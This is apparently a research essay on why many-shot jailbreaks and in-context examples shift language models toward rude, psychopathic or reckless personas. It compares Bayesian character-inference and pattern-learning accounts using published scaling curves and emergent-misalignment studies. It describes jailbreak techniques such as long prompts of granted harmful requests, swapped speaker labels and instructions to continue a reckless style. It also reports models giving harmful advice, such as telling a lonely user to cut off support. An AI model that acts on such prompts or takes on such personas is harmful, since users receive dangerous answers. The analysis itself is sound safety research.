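While the rude character is still improbable, each remark doubles its probability and lowers the score by ln 2, or 0.69, so the curve is a straight line on ordinary axes. After the crossover, at a little over 13 remarks, each further remark halves the chance that the speaker is polite. Once the insult is nearly certain, the score almost equals that chance, so it also halves with each remark, which makes the fall exponential. The score approaches zero in this example, but it would level off at 0.22 if the rude character gave the insult only 80% of the time.

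A power law with no floor shrinks by the same factor every time the number of examples doubles. The score in the table instead falls by a factor of 2.4 from 5 remarks to 10, and by a factor of 250 from 10 to 20. On logarithmic axes, this curve would bend downwards more and more steeply, whereas Anthropic's points settled onto a straight line.

Psychologists who study practice describe the difference using the relative learning rate, the share of the remaining improvement that each trial brings. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains that this rate is constant for an exponential and falls for a power law. Once our two-character model is past its crossover, every remark removes half the remaining doubt. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, an example removes about 5% of what remains after ten examples and 0.5% after a hundred. So the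 measured curves imply that each later example removes a smaller share of what remains, contrary to what exact updating between two characters implies.

Exact updating would also be faster than the change seen in experiments. In the real experiments, the examples in the prompt are the same kind of reply as the one being measured. Suppose a psychopathic character gives the malign answer to a personality question 99% of the time and the Assistant gives it 1% of the time. Each malign answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the psychopathic character by 99. If those odds start at 1 to 10,000, two examples make the characters about equally likely, and a third makes the psychopathic character about 97 times as likely as the Assistant. Even if the odds start at one to a trillion, six examples are enough to make the characters about equally likely. Yet the five models that Anthropic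 tested needed up to about 128 examples before they gave the psychopathic answer almost every time.

This is a general problem for the two-character version. The more reliably the Assistant avoids a behaviour, the stronger the evidence that another character is speaking when that behaviour appears under the Assistant's name. With a well-trained Assistant, the model should therefore switch its guess to the other character after a handful of examples.

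### Discounting later examples

Bigelow and colleagues deal with this by making the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. If it grows with the square root, the log odds in our example reach zero when

0.69 × √N = 9.21

which makes √N about 13.3 and N about 177. The crossover moves from 13 remarks to 177, a much more realistic figure.

The curve still isn't a power law. With 50, 100, 200 and 400 remarks, the scores are 4.3, 2.4, 0.44 and 0.0095, so each doubling shrinks the score by a larger factor than the one before. After the crossover, the score falls exponentially in √N, which is slower than an exponential in N but faster than any power law.

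When the score is small, it is roughly 1 divided by the odds of the rude character. For the score to equal C/n^α, the odds must therefore equal n^α/C, and their logarithm must grow as α × ln n. This requires a discount under which the hundredth example adds only about a hundredth as much to the logarithm as the first, compared with about a twentieth under the square-root discount.

Bigelow and colleagues derive their discount in an appendix. They assume that the negative log-likelihood of each successive example falls as a power law, as Anthropic had measured. Adding these values up over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). On their assumptions, an ideal Bayesian learner would accumulate a total proportional to N, and the discount is the ratio between the two totals. Because the formula assumes the power law, its good fit can't explain why the power law holds.

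The formula also doesn't reproduce the power law it was built from. When α is 0.5, it predicts the exponential decline in √N described above. This mismatch would hardly show in their tests, which compared predicted with actual probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly the same, but the negative log-likelihood is a hundred times smaller for the second.

Could repetition justify the discount? A hundred invented rude replies, all written by one model for one purpose, probably resemble each other. A textbook result in statistics gives the size of this effect in the simplest case. If every pair of observations has correlation r, then N of them are worth

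N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, ten remarks are worth 5.3 and a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of remarks is ever worth more than ten. Our model needs a little over 13 to reach the crossover, so it would never get there. This kind of repetition sets a ceiling on the evidence, but in the experiments later examples go on having an effect.

A more complicated pattern of resemblance might produce a square root. But the discount is a fitted number until someone says what the pattern is and then shows that the discount shrinks when the examples are more varied.

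### Averaging over questions

The power law may appear only in the average, as it can with repeated attempts at a jailbreak. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examined 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests individually, and found that for each one the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance of success at one attempt. Near zero, the problems are spread evenly when b is 1 and become denser towards zero when b is below 1.

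None of this is directly about in-context examples. To apply it to them, we have to replace p with the speed at which the score for one question falls as examples are added to the prompt. An exponent of 0.5 then requires many questions whose scores fall very slowly. If speeds range from zero to some maximum and follow this density over the whole range, a tenth of the questions must have scores that fall at less than a hundredth of the maximum speed.

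An experiment that stops at 256 examples is less demanding, since a power law only has to hold over that range. Take 63 imaginary questions whose scores all start at 10 and fall exponentially. On 32 of them, each example removes 63% of the score. Another 16 fall a quarter as fast, 8 a quarter as fast again, and so on down to a single question that barely moves:

| Examples | Fastest questions | Slowest question | Average of all 63 | Exact power law, exponent 0.5 |
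|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 16 | below 0.001 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | below 0.001 | 9.4 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 256 | below 0.001 | 7.8 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The average matches the power law almost perfectly up to 16 examples, although no single question follows one. The average then begins to fall faster than the power law, because there are no more questions with slow enough declines to keep it on the curve.

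Psychologists have found this problem in human data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory for the sense of balance, describes a re-analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 24 experiments in which 475 people learned a skill. An exponential described the learning better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging biased the results towards a power law. Similarly, in the balance data, the power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 data points together.

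The precedent is encouraging for defenders of character inference, but the averaging argument needs the rude character to take over at very different speeds in the cases being averaged. On their view, the model guesses who is speaking from the examples in the prompt, and the guess is the same whichever question comes at the end. Questions may differ in their starting score or floor, but the rude character should take over at the same speed for all of them. Differences between prompts are unlikely to vary the speed enough, because each prompt is a random selection from the same pool of examples, so long prompts should contain about the same evidence per example.

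A defender could reply that the final question is evidence too. A question about self-harm might make the careful Assistant much more likely than a question about buying a guitar would. The prior odds would then vary between questions, which would spread out the crossover points. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (Kornell and Bjork, 2025) describes the same situation in human memory. If memories start with different strengths and all fade at a steady rate, the share that people can recall drops slowly at first, quickly while most of the memories are passing the threshold for recall, and then slowly again. The average curve mostly reflects the spread of starting strengths.

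An average over questions could look like a power law if the prior odds were spread in the right way. But if each example doubles the odds, a question whose crossover comes at 200 examples must have prior odds of about 1 to 10^60. Odds that low are hard to believe, so the averaging argument also seems to need a discount on the evidence from each example.

### A continuous range of characters

All these calculations assume two fixed characters, which isn't very plausible. Marks and colleagues describe a distribution over many versions of the Assistant. Bigelow and colleagues write their general theory as an integral over a space of concepts, then narrow it to two cases, in which one character is either present or absent.

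Suppose instead that speakers can be rude any percentage of the time, from 0 to 100. We can reuse the Bayesian estimate from the telephone caller, which begins as if we had already heard ten remarks, one of them rude. If all n remarks since then have been rude, the chance that the next one will be civil is

0.9 × 10/(n + 10) = 0.9 × (1 + n/10)^(−1)

This is the bounded power law that Anthropic tried, with an exponent of 1 and a flat start lasting about ten examples. The chance of a civil remark is 45% after 10 examples, 9% after 90 and 0.9% after 990. When this chance is small, the negative log-likelihood of a rude remark is almost equal to it, and so also follows the power law.

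No discount was needed. With only two possible characters, the one doubt left after a hundred rude remarks is whether the speaker is the polite one after all, and each new rude remark makes that less likely. With a continuous range of characters, the remaining doubt is whether the speaker is rude 97% or 99.5% of the time, which another rude remark does little to settle.

This calculation explains the exponent less well, because it gives a fixed value of 1, whereas Anthropic found that the exponent grew with the size of the model. Changing the number of imagined remarks, or how many of them were rude, alters the height of the curve and the length of the flat start but not the exponent. The exponent is also 1 for a speaker who is rude only 70% of the time. The error in estimating that percentage shrinks as 1/√n, and the resulting increase in negative log-likelihood is proportional to the square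 of the error, so the average negative log-likelihood approaches its minimum as 1/n.

Statisticians do get smaller exponents when there is no limit to the number of things to estimate and more data keeps revealing finer detail. Estimating a character with many traits might be such a case. But a defender would need to derive the measured exponents from some description of characters, and none of the accounts discussed so far does this.

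Another weakness of this version is that it has no rival character that starts with low prior odds and overtakes the Assistant at a crossover point. The speaker changes gradually, which "the Assistant is getting ruder" describes better than "someone else is speaking". The arithmetic is also the same as that of an attention head averaging its examples. Character inference can therefore predict a power law naturally, but only in a form whose curve looks just like the one pattern learning predicts.

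### Fitting the curves to real models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the curves directly. They derived a formula from Bayes' rule and checked whether it described models better than three alternatives. For a rude character and the Assistant, their formula for the probability of the next rude reply is

P = [w·R^(Kn+1) + (1 − w)·A^(Kn+1)] / [w·R^(Kn) + (1 − w)·A^(Kn)]

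Here w is the prior probability of the rude character, and R and A are the probabilities of such a reply from the rude character and from the Assistant. The formula treats all the examples as identical. When K is 1, it describes exact updating, and the probability of such a reply starts close to A and ends at R.

K measures how much each example counts. It is the same for every example, unlike the discount of Bigelow and colleagues, so the curve still ends in an exponential. If R is 0.99, A is 0.01 and w is one in 10,000, the crossover comes after 2 examples when K is 1 and after 40 when K is 0.05.

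Arora and colleagues found values of that size. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, K was 0.067 for Machiavellianism, 0.064 for psychopathy and 0.026 for narcissism, so each example counted for only 2.6% to 6.7% of what it would for an exact updater. They include K because an example can contain several tokens and some examples are more informative than others. Neither reason obviously leads to such small fractions, so K, too, is fitted to the data without an explanation for its size.

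It may still measure something real. Bigelow and colleagues used the same model with a different formula and also found that narcissism had a later crossover than the other traits. They suggest that the narcissism questions give a weaker signal of the trait.

The alternatives to the Bayesian formula were Anthropic's plain and bounded power laws and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped in the logarithm of the number of examples. Arora and colleagues fitted all four to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used three sets of personality questions, two sets of reasoning questions and a set of many-shot jailbreaks, with 50 long prompts for each combination of model and task. The error is the typical gap between curve and data, divided by the average probability in the data. The rows for separate tasks are averages of their detailed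 results:

| Average error | Bayesian | Bounded power law | Logistic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 0.163 | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| Personality questions | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | 0.622 | 0.645 | 0.622 | 0.656 |

Most of the differences in overall error were not statistically significant. The logistic curve did have a significantly lower error than the Bayesian one, but it is not based on any theory of updating. It also had more adjustable parameters, as did the bounded power law.

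The jailbreaks account for nearly two thirds of the Bayesian formula's overall error, and all four curves fit them badly. The formula's overall error is very slightly lower than the bounded power law's, and that difference comes entirely from the jailbreak test on one model, Gemma 7B. On the personality questions, where guessing which character is speaking should matter most, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error in one of 21 combinations of model and trait.

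Arora and colleagues measured all these errors on raw probabilities. The two theories' curves, an exponential and a power law, differ most once the behaviour is nearly certain, but the comparison was weakest there because those differences barely show up in raw probabilities.

The Bayesian formula did better on synthetic data. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, so that the right answer was known in advance. The curves fitted the full data about equally well. The researchers then fitted each curve to only the beginning of the data and used it to predict the rest. These are the errors, averaged over five sizes of model:

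| Share of the data used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

With the first 5% of the data, the Bayesian formula clearly performed best. With 10%, the plain power law performed as well, and with 20%, all four formulas performed almost equally well. The Bayesian formula's early advantage could help forecast the results of long prompts from those of short ones. But it is weak evidence about the mechanism, especially since the artificial text really did come from a few fixed sources, as the formula assumes.

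The fitted numbers made sense on this data. The five sources had been equally common in training, and the formula recovered roughly equal prior probabilities for them. Longer examples, which carry more information, gave a higher K. A plain power law has no parameters to check this way.

Arora and colleagues also use the shape of the curves to argue against pattern learning. They report that curves that flatten at both ends tended to fit real models better than a plain power law, and conclude that Anthropic's calculation with a single attention head can't describe the true mechanism. That conclusion seems premature. In the calculation, the weight on the start token is c/(n + c), which is nearly constant when n is small compared with c, so the curve starts flat and approaches a plain power law only for long prompts.

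They consider their results compatible with a Bayesian account, but other curves fit equally well, so they write, "we do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners".

### Measurements that would decide more

The published curves are strong evidence against one version of character inference, in which the model infers which of two fixed characters is speaking and gives every example full weight. They don't favour pattern learning over versions in which the model gives examples less weight or considers a continuous range of characters. Fitting curves to the same averages more carefully is unlikely to change this, because all the remaining explanations have enough adjustable parameters to fit a smooth decline.

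Curves for single questions would be more informative. A researcher could fix one long series of rude exchanges and, after every few exchanges, measure the score for each of several hundred final questions. If the model chooses between two characters, the curves should differ in height but fall at the same speed after the crossover, because they all depend on one guess. If the power law comes from averaging, the single curves should be exponentials with very different speeds, which would count against the idea of one shared guess. If each curve is already a power law, averaging isn't the cause, and a continuous range or an averaging attention head becomes the better explanation. The researcher would need to report negative log-likelihoods and continue measuring well past the crossover, where the shapes differ.

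Mixed prompts could test whether the model recognises distinct characters. The prompts used by Anthropic and by Bigelow and colleagues contained only examples that fitted the trait. Suppose that 70 replies out of 100 are rude and 30 are civil, in random order. A model choosing between a character who is rude 95% of the time and one who is rude 5% of the time would become certain of the rude one, because each rude reply beyond the number of civil ones multiplies the odds by 19. Its next reply would then have a 95% chance of being rude, well above the share in the prompt. A model that estimates a speaker's rudeness on a continuous scale would settle near 70%, and so would an attention head that averages its examples. A rate near 95% would be hard to explain unless the model had recognised a stored type of character.

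Even an overshoot would not show whether that type is a kind of person or only a kind of text. A rude person has habits other than insulting people who ask for directions, so the next test is whether a prompt full of insults also changes behaviour that none of its examples contain.

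## Whether one bad habit brings a whole character with it

A man who insults strangers may also boast or be unkind to waiters. If a prompt full of insults makes a model guess that someone like him is speaking, those traits should appear in its replies too. If the model has only picked up the habit of insulting people, the rest of its behaviour should stay the same.

Most of the published evidence is about one trait spreading to new topics, as when a model moves from insults about cooking to insults about football. A rule such as "answer questions rudely" would be enough to explain that. If the model also began to boast, that would be a new trait, which is much harder to explain without a character, because the main thing connecting insults and boasting is the sort of person who does both.

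### From one kind of misuse to another

Anthropic tested whether many-shot jailbreaking carries over from one category of misuse to another. The final request asked for help with deception. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category. Examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Most of the categories Anthropic tested followed this pattern, and the part of the team working separately on HarmBench also found that varied examples mattered.

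The discrimination examples were strong enough to have an effect, since similar prompts made Claude 2.0 grant about two thirds of requests in their own category. Prompt length doesn't explain the failure, because prompts with the same number of more varied examples succeeded. This counts against the simplest weakened-refusal view, in which any long prompt would work.

The pattern-learning view easily explains the result. Examples from one category share a subject as well as an assistant that complies, so the pattern to continue is "help with discrimination", whereas varied examples share only the compliance. Similarly, in Anthropic's calculation with a single attention head, averaging cancels out the differences between examples and leaves what they share.

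The character-inference view has more trouble explaining cases where one bad habit doesn't bring others with it. Someone willing to write bigoted material would probably be willing to write lies too, and a model trained on a lot of writing about people should expect this. Bayes' rule can reconcile the view with these cases, because examples of bigoted writing alone fit a character with only that habit as well as they fit one who is willing to do harm in general.

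Suppose a model considers three speakers. Before reading the prompt, it gives a probability of 98.9% to a polite speaker, 1% to one who is rude only about cooking, and 0.1% to one who is rude about everything. The rude speakers give rude replies 90% of the time on the topics that provoke them. All other replies have a 1% chance of being rude. The final question is about football, which none of the examples mention:

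| Examples in the prompt | Rude only about cooking | Rude about everything | Chance of a rude reply about football |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 rude replies about cooking | 91% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 rude replies each about cooking, music, gardening and travel | almost 0% | almost 100% | 90% |

Both prompts rule out the polite speaker. But the two rude speakers are equally likely to be rude about cooking, so the cooking examples leave the odds between them at 10 to 1, where they started. A thousand more such examples wouldn't change this. Each rude reply on another topic multiplies the odds in favour of the generally rude speaker by 90.

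This reproduces Anthropic's result, but only because the model's prior gives narrow faults a higher probability than general ones. If we swap those two probabilities, the cooking examples alone make a rude reply about football 82% likely. Nobody measured the real model's prior odds beforehand, so the Bayesian account could have fitted either outcome. Also, a speaker who is bigoted on request but scrupulous about everything else is barely a character, and seems more like the Assistant with a special rule for one subject.

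### Changing the speaker labels

The model's guess about character should also depend on who appears to be speaking. Anthropic tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes considerably changed the starting height of the power-law curve but left its exponent about the same.

The best explanation for why insults under another label still affect the model is that it infers who is writing the answers, whatever the label. If it were revising its opinion of the Assistant in particular, those insults should have had little effect. In each layout, one party asks questions, another answers them rudely, and the next reply belongs to the rude one. On this account, "Assistant" is just a name that post-training has tied to a polite character. A different name changes the prior odds, and so how likely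 an insult is at the start, but each insult still shifts the model's guess in the same way.

Anthropic has some evidence for this reply. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. The model therefore seems to infer from the text which label stands for the user and which for the assistant.

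The constant exponent is still a little awkward for the view that the model is updating its guess about the character. Under exact updating, an insult reveals more when it comes from a speaker with a reputation for politeness. A speaker called "Answer" has less of that reputation, so each insult should count for less, and the speed of the change should differ as well as its starting point. Under pattern learning, a question followed by an insult is about equally easy to continue with any pair of labels. However, the pattern-learning view also has to appeal to post-training to explain why the starting point moved.

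### Reckless advice that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then turned hostile. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2025) found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. They attribute this to a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and report that telling a model to put the context first strengthened the effect.

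Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied the effect with more controls. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples in which a user asks about money or extreme sports and gets reckless advice. They then asked it a question from a set of 64, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answer. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each subject.

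About 31% of the answers were misaligned after the financial examples and 32% after the sports examples. The rates were nearly as high, at 29% and 31%, on the 35 questions that were unrelated to money, physical danger, health or crime. For instance, when a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended that they cut off their existing social support to force themselves to adapt. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found similar rates.

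The weakened-refusal view does little to explain this. The eight pieces of advice totaled fewer than 300 words, so the prompt was not long, and a model has no reason to refuse a question about loneliness.

The result clearly shows that recklessness can spread from money to friendship. It is less clear whether other traits come with it, because a single alignment score combines recklessness with cruelty and dishonesty. Liu and colleagues also tried 35 new questions, five for each of seven personality traits, and found that 53% to 68% of answers were misaligned, depending on the subject and layout of the examples.

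Since each trait accounts for a seventh of the questions, the misaligned answers must have come from questions about at least four traits. But an answer can be reckless whatever trait the question was meant to bring out, so this doesn't show that the model took on several new traits.

### The same words, presented differently

Liu and colleagues then kept the reckless financial advice the same and changed how the prompt presented it. These are Gemini's rates of misaligned answers to the original 64 questions:

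| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Example exchanges, with the next reply left open | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to carry on in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

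If the model were simply copying patterns, it should have responded to the exchanges regardless of how they were labeled. The character-inference view explains the labels' effect better, because an exchange labeled as a bad example or another person's case is weak evidence about who is speaking now.

The last three rows fit it less well. A log of an assistant's replies should be good evidence about the assistant, but it had little effect. The documents contained no evidence about the current speaker, but they had the largest effect once the prompt told the model to imitate them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would explain this. A model that plays a reckless adviser on request may not have changed its guess about who is speaking.

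The instruction had no such effect by itself. When Liu and colleagues paired it with sensible advice of the same length, none of the answers were misaligned. They also found that a description of the behaviour could replace the examples. This is consistent with the model using both descriptions and examples to guess who is speaking, but a model that was just following instructions would also respond to a description.

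Another experiment tested whether it mattered who had given the advice. The researchers put the same text either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool it had called. With the instruction to carry on, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers rose by roughly 45 percentage points in both cases. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time after financial advice in the assistant's turns and 19% after sports advice, but less than 2% when the advice came from the tool. Grok's results fit the character-inference view and Gemini's do not, since a tool's output is not evidence about the assistant's personality.

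Without the instruction, no version produced more than 5% misaligned answers. So eight reckless replies in the assistant's own history were not enough to change either model's general behaviour. This matters for multi-turn escalation, where the assistant's earlier replies are supposed to help shift the model's guess about which character is speaking. Perhaps the model's prior odds favour the Assistant so heavily in a real chat that eight replies make little difference. Repeating the test with fifty or a hundred replies would show whether this is right.

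### Where the effect fails

The spread of reckless advice depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, and the effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 than in Gemini. A set of downloadable Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most refused or became incoherent.

In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them. The effect faded in longer prompts as refusals became more common, whereas many-shot jailbreaks become more effective with more examples. If each example were further evidence of a reckless speaker, longer prompts should have strengthened the effect. The model may also become more confident that the prompt is an attack, which would be a guess about the document rather than the speaker.

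The subject of the examples mattered too. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used one fixed set of examples per subject, reckless financial advice led to misaligned answers 40% of the time and bad medical advice only 5%. This gap is hard to explain by what the advice reveals about character, since a doctor who gives dangerous advice seems to reveal at least as much as a financial adviser who does.

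The training results may also be less reliable than they first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the spread of misbehaviour after narrow training is sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in reply length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. If training had selected a stable character, reply length shouldn't have mattered so much.

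*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models that had received harmless training data alongside the bad data or after it. Their misbehaviour seemed to have gone, but it returned when the test questions contained cues from the original training, and it included kinds that the training data had never shown. A habit tied to a cue would explain why the misbehaviour returned when it did, but not why it included new kinds. A character that the cue brings back seems to explain those better.

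### Obedient or malicious

An assistant that grants a hundred harmful requests might enjoy doing harm, or it might do whatever anyone asks. Marks and colleagues draw a similar distinction for training, arguing that insecure code nobody asked for is evidence of malice, while the same code written on request is evidence of obedience. They compare the requested code to a child being praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act rather than to bully.

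Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but this did not happen when the user's requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Betley and colleagues also prevented it by giving the code a harmless purpose, such as teaching security. The code was essentially the same, so a simple habit of writing it can't explain the difference.

Many-shot jailbreaking mostly uses examples in which the assistant grants a request, so by this reasoning it should bring out an obedient speaker. Liu and colleagues instead used examples of bad advice, which suggest someone reckless or ill-intentioned. This might explain why eight of their examples affected answers to unrelated questions, while Anthropic's discrimination examples did not carry over even to deception. But the two studies also used different models and questions. And an obedient speaker should have helped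 with deception too, so the narrow prompts don't seem to have produced one.

The success rate of a jailbreak can't distinguish these possibilities, because they all lead the model to grant the next harmful request. Other questions could. After a long prompt of granted requests, one would expect roughly the following:

| Final message | Obedient speaker | Malicious speaker | Habit of granting such requests |
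|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Grants it | Grants it | Grants it |
| A question about Cantonese opera | Helpful answer | Insulting or misleading answer | Helpful answer |
| "Do you enjoy upsetting people?" | No | Yes, or a lie | No |
| A user insists that 7 + 5 = 13 | Gives in | Could do either | Politely disagrees |

Nobody appears to have published this test for a many-shot prompt. Liu and colleagues come closest with their new questions, but these followed only eight examples, none of which involved granting a harmful request, and the results don't separate one trait from another. Anthropic had suitable material in its misuse requests, personality questions and harmless questions, but in most of its experiments it drew the examples and the final question from the same set.

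Crossing those sets would take little work. A prompt full of insults, followed by a misuse request, would be particularly useful because a hostile speaker has no special reason to be helpful. If the insults made the model more compliant, that would suggest a general weakening of its safeguards. Researchers could also give examples of psychopathic answers and then ask about narcissism, vanity or an interest in science. Personality questionnaires measure how strongly such traits go together in people, so before running the test, researchers could write down how far each one should shift.

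## Whether the model's internal state drifts turn by turn

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure its internal activity after every turn instead of judging its character only from what it writes. If the character-inference view is right, this activity should contain something like a belief about who is speaking, and a successful multi-turn attack should move that belief away from the Assistant. But the model writes about half of the conversation, and as we have seen, the replies of a model that updates perfectly can't shift its own belief on average.

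### What exact updating allows

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rude speaker, who is rude in 90% of replies, and 0.8 to a polite one, who is rude in 10%. If it writes its replies in line with that mixture, the next one has a 26% chance of being rude. The model then reads what it wrote and updates:

| Replies so far | Chance of this happening | Belief in the rude speaker |
|---|---|---|
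| None | – | 0.20 |
| One rude | 26% | 0.69 |
| One polite | 74% | 0.03 |
| Two rude | 17% | 0.95 |
| One of each | 18% | 0.20 |
| Two polite | 65% | 0.003 |

The average belief, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 0.2 after one or two replies, and would be after any number. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. But the belief changes a great deal within single conversations. Out of 100 long conversations, it would rise towards 1 in about 20 and fall towards 0 in the other 80.

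A conversation that slides from politeness into rudeness is therefore compatible with exact updating, and so is a collection of conversations chosen because they ended badly. In conversations with two rude replies, the belief rises from 0.2 to 0.69 to 0.95, which looks like steady drift. To detect real drift, we have to average the belief over all the conversations, including the uneventful ones.

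If that average does move, the cause must be the user's messages, a selected history or a departure from Bayes' rule.

### Tests with coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for such departures from exact Bayesian updating. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 flips of a biased coin, had it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the average share of heads changed as the sequence went on. An exact updater can't learn anything about a coin from flips it has made up, so the average should stay level. It mostly stayed level over 25 invented flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models deviated more often over 100 flips.

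The models did worse on other tasks. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They also point out that small lapses add up over a long sequence. If an assistant occasionally wrote something out of character and then treated it as evidence about itself, it might drift even without an attacker.

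A conversation is more complicated than a series of coin flips. The order of the flips doesn't matter, but a user's tenth question usually differs from the first, so the rate of rude replies can legitimately change as the questions change. Only the belief about the speaker has to stay constant on average, and nobody can read that belief directly from the replies.

The following year, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. The models started with a bias towards heads but updated in broadly the right way. Telling the base models how biased the coin was had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Example flips changed their predictions much more.

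The researchers then switched the coin partway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that did so 25% of the time. The models' predictions fitted best if older flips counted for less. With a discount factor γ, a flip counts for γ as much after one more flip, γ² after two, and so on, so the total weight of all past flips can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). These are the fitted factors for the three models tested both before and after instruction tuning (a form of post-training), with that limit in brackets:

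| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Instruction tuning made two models discount old coin flips faster and the third discount them more slowly. Discounting makes sense when the coin may have changed, so the same models might discount less if the coin stayed the same. If a model discounted evidence about a speaker this way, its belief would depend mostly on the last few messages. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, later examples add less than earlier ones. Discounting old evidence fits many-shot jailbreaking poorly, because it would limit the total to about eight examples' worth of evidence, leaving little for the hundredth example to add.

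Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact tests but argue that the failures make predictions only slightly worse. After 256 observations of a two-outcome process, Qwen2.5 7B's predictions were on average only 0.020 bits worse than an exact updater's. Predicting 58% where the right answer is 50% is worse by about the same amount. An error of this size hardly matters for one prediction, but it could matter a good deal over a long conversation if it favoured the same side at every turn. The average does not show whether the errors favour one side.

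### Overreaction and entrenchment

The direction of an updating error also matters. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models one coin flip per turn for 100 turns, which is closer to a chat. It reports that predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to the middle and larger ones frequently became overconfident.

Our example of the rude and polite speakers shows how such errors would affect a model that reads its own replies. Suppose the model overreacts and counts each reply twice. Its belief in the rude speaker then goes from 0.2 to 0.95 after a rude reply and to 0.003 after a polite one, for an average of 0.25. The average is still about 0.25 after a second reply, so nearly all of the increase comes from the first. If the model instead underreacts and gives each reply half its proper weight, the average falls from 0.2 to 0.17, which means the model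 becomes more confident, on average, in the polite speaker it already favoured.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found this second pattern, called belief entrenchment, when models reasoned at length about a question. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured a claim at the start and end of the reasoning. The questions concerned future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. If a model updated properly, its starting belief would not predict the direction of the change. But across many models and kinds of prompt, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

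These are opinions about the world rather than beliefs about the speaker, so the comparison is loose. If the pattern carries over, a model that starts with a high probability that it is voicing the Assistant should raise that probability as it processes its own replies. Refusals left in a conversation do seem to strengthen later ones. In that case, drift away from the Assistant would have to come mainly from what users write or which replies they leave in the history.

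### Finding a direction for the Assistant

To track the Assistant over a conversation, Lu and colleagues needed to measure, from a model's internal activity, how Assistant-like its replies were. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and had the models answer 240 questions in each role. Another model checked whether the answers fitted the role. For every role with enough suitable answers, the researchers averaged the internal activity during those answers, and they did the same for answers given in the model's default manner.

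The Assistant Axis is the model's average activity as the default Assistant minus its average activity across all the roles it fully played. A reply's position on the axis is how far the model's activity during that reply lies in this direction, so higher positions are closer to the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the largest difference among the roles without using the default average. It ran in nearly the same direction, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The roles fell in much the same places in all three models. The main differences between roles were also nearly the same in Gemma's base version, so this arrangement probably comes from pretraining.

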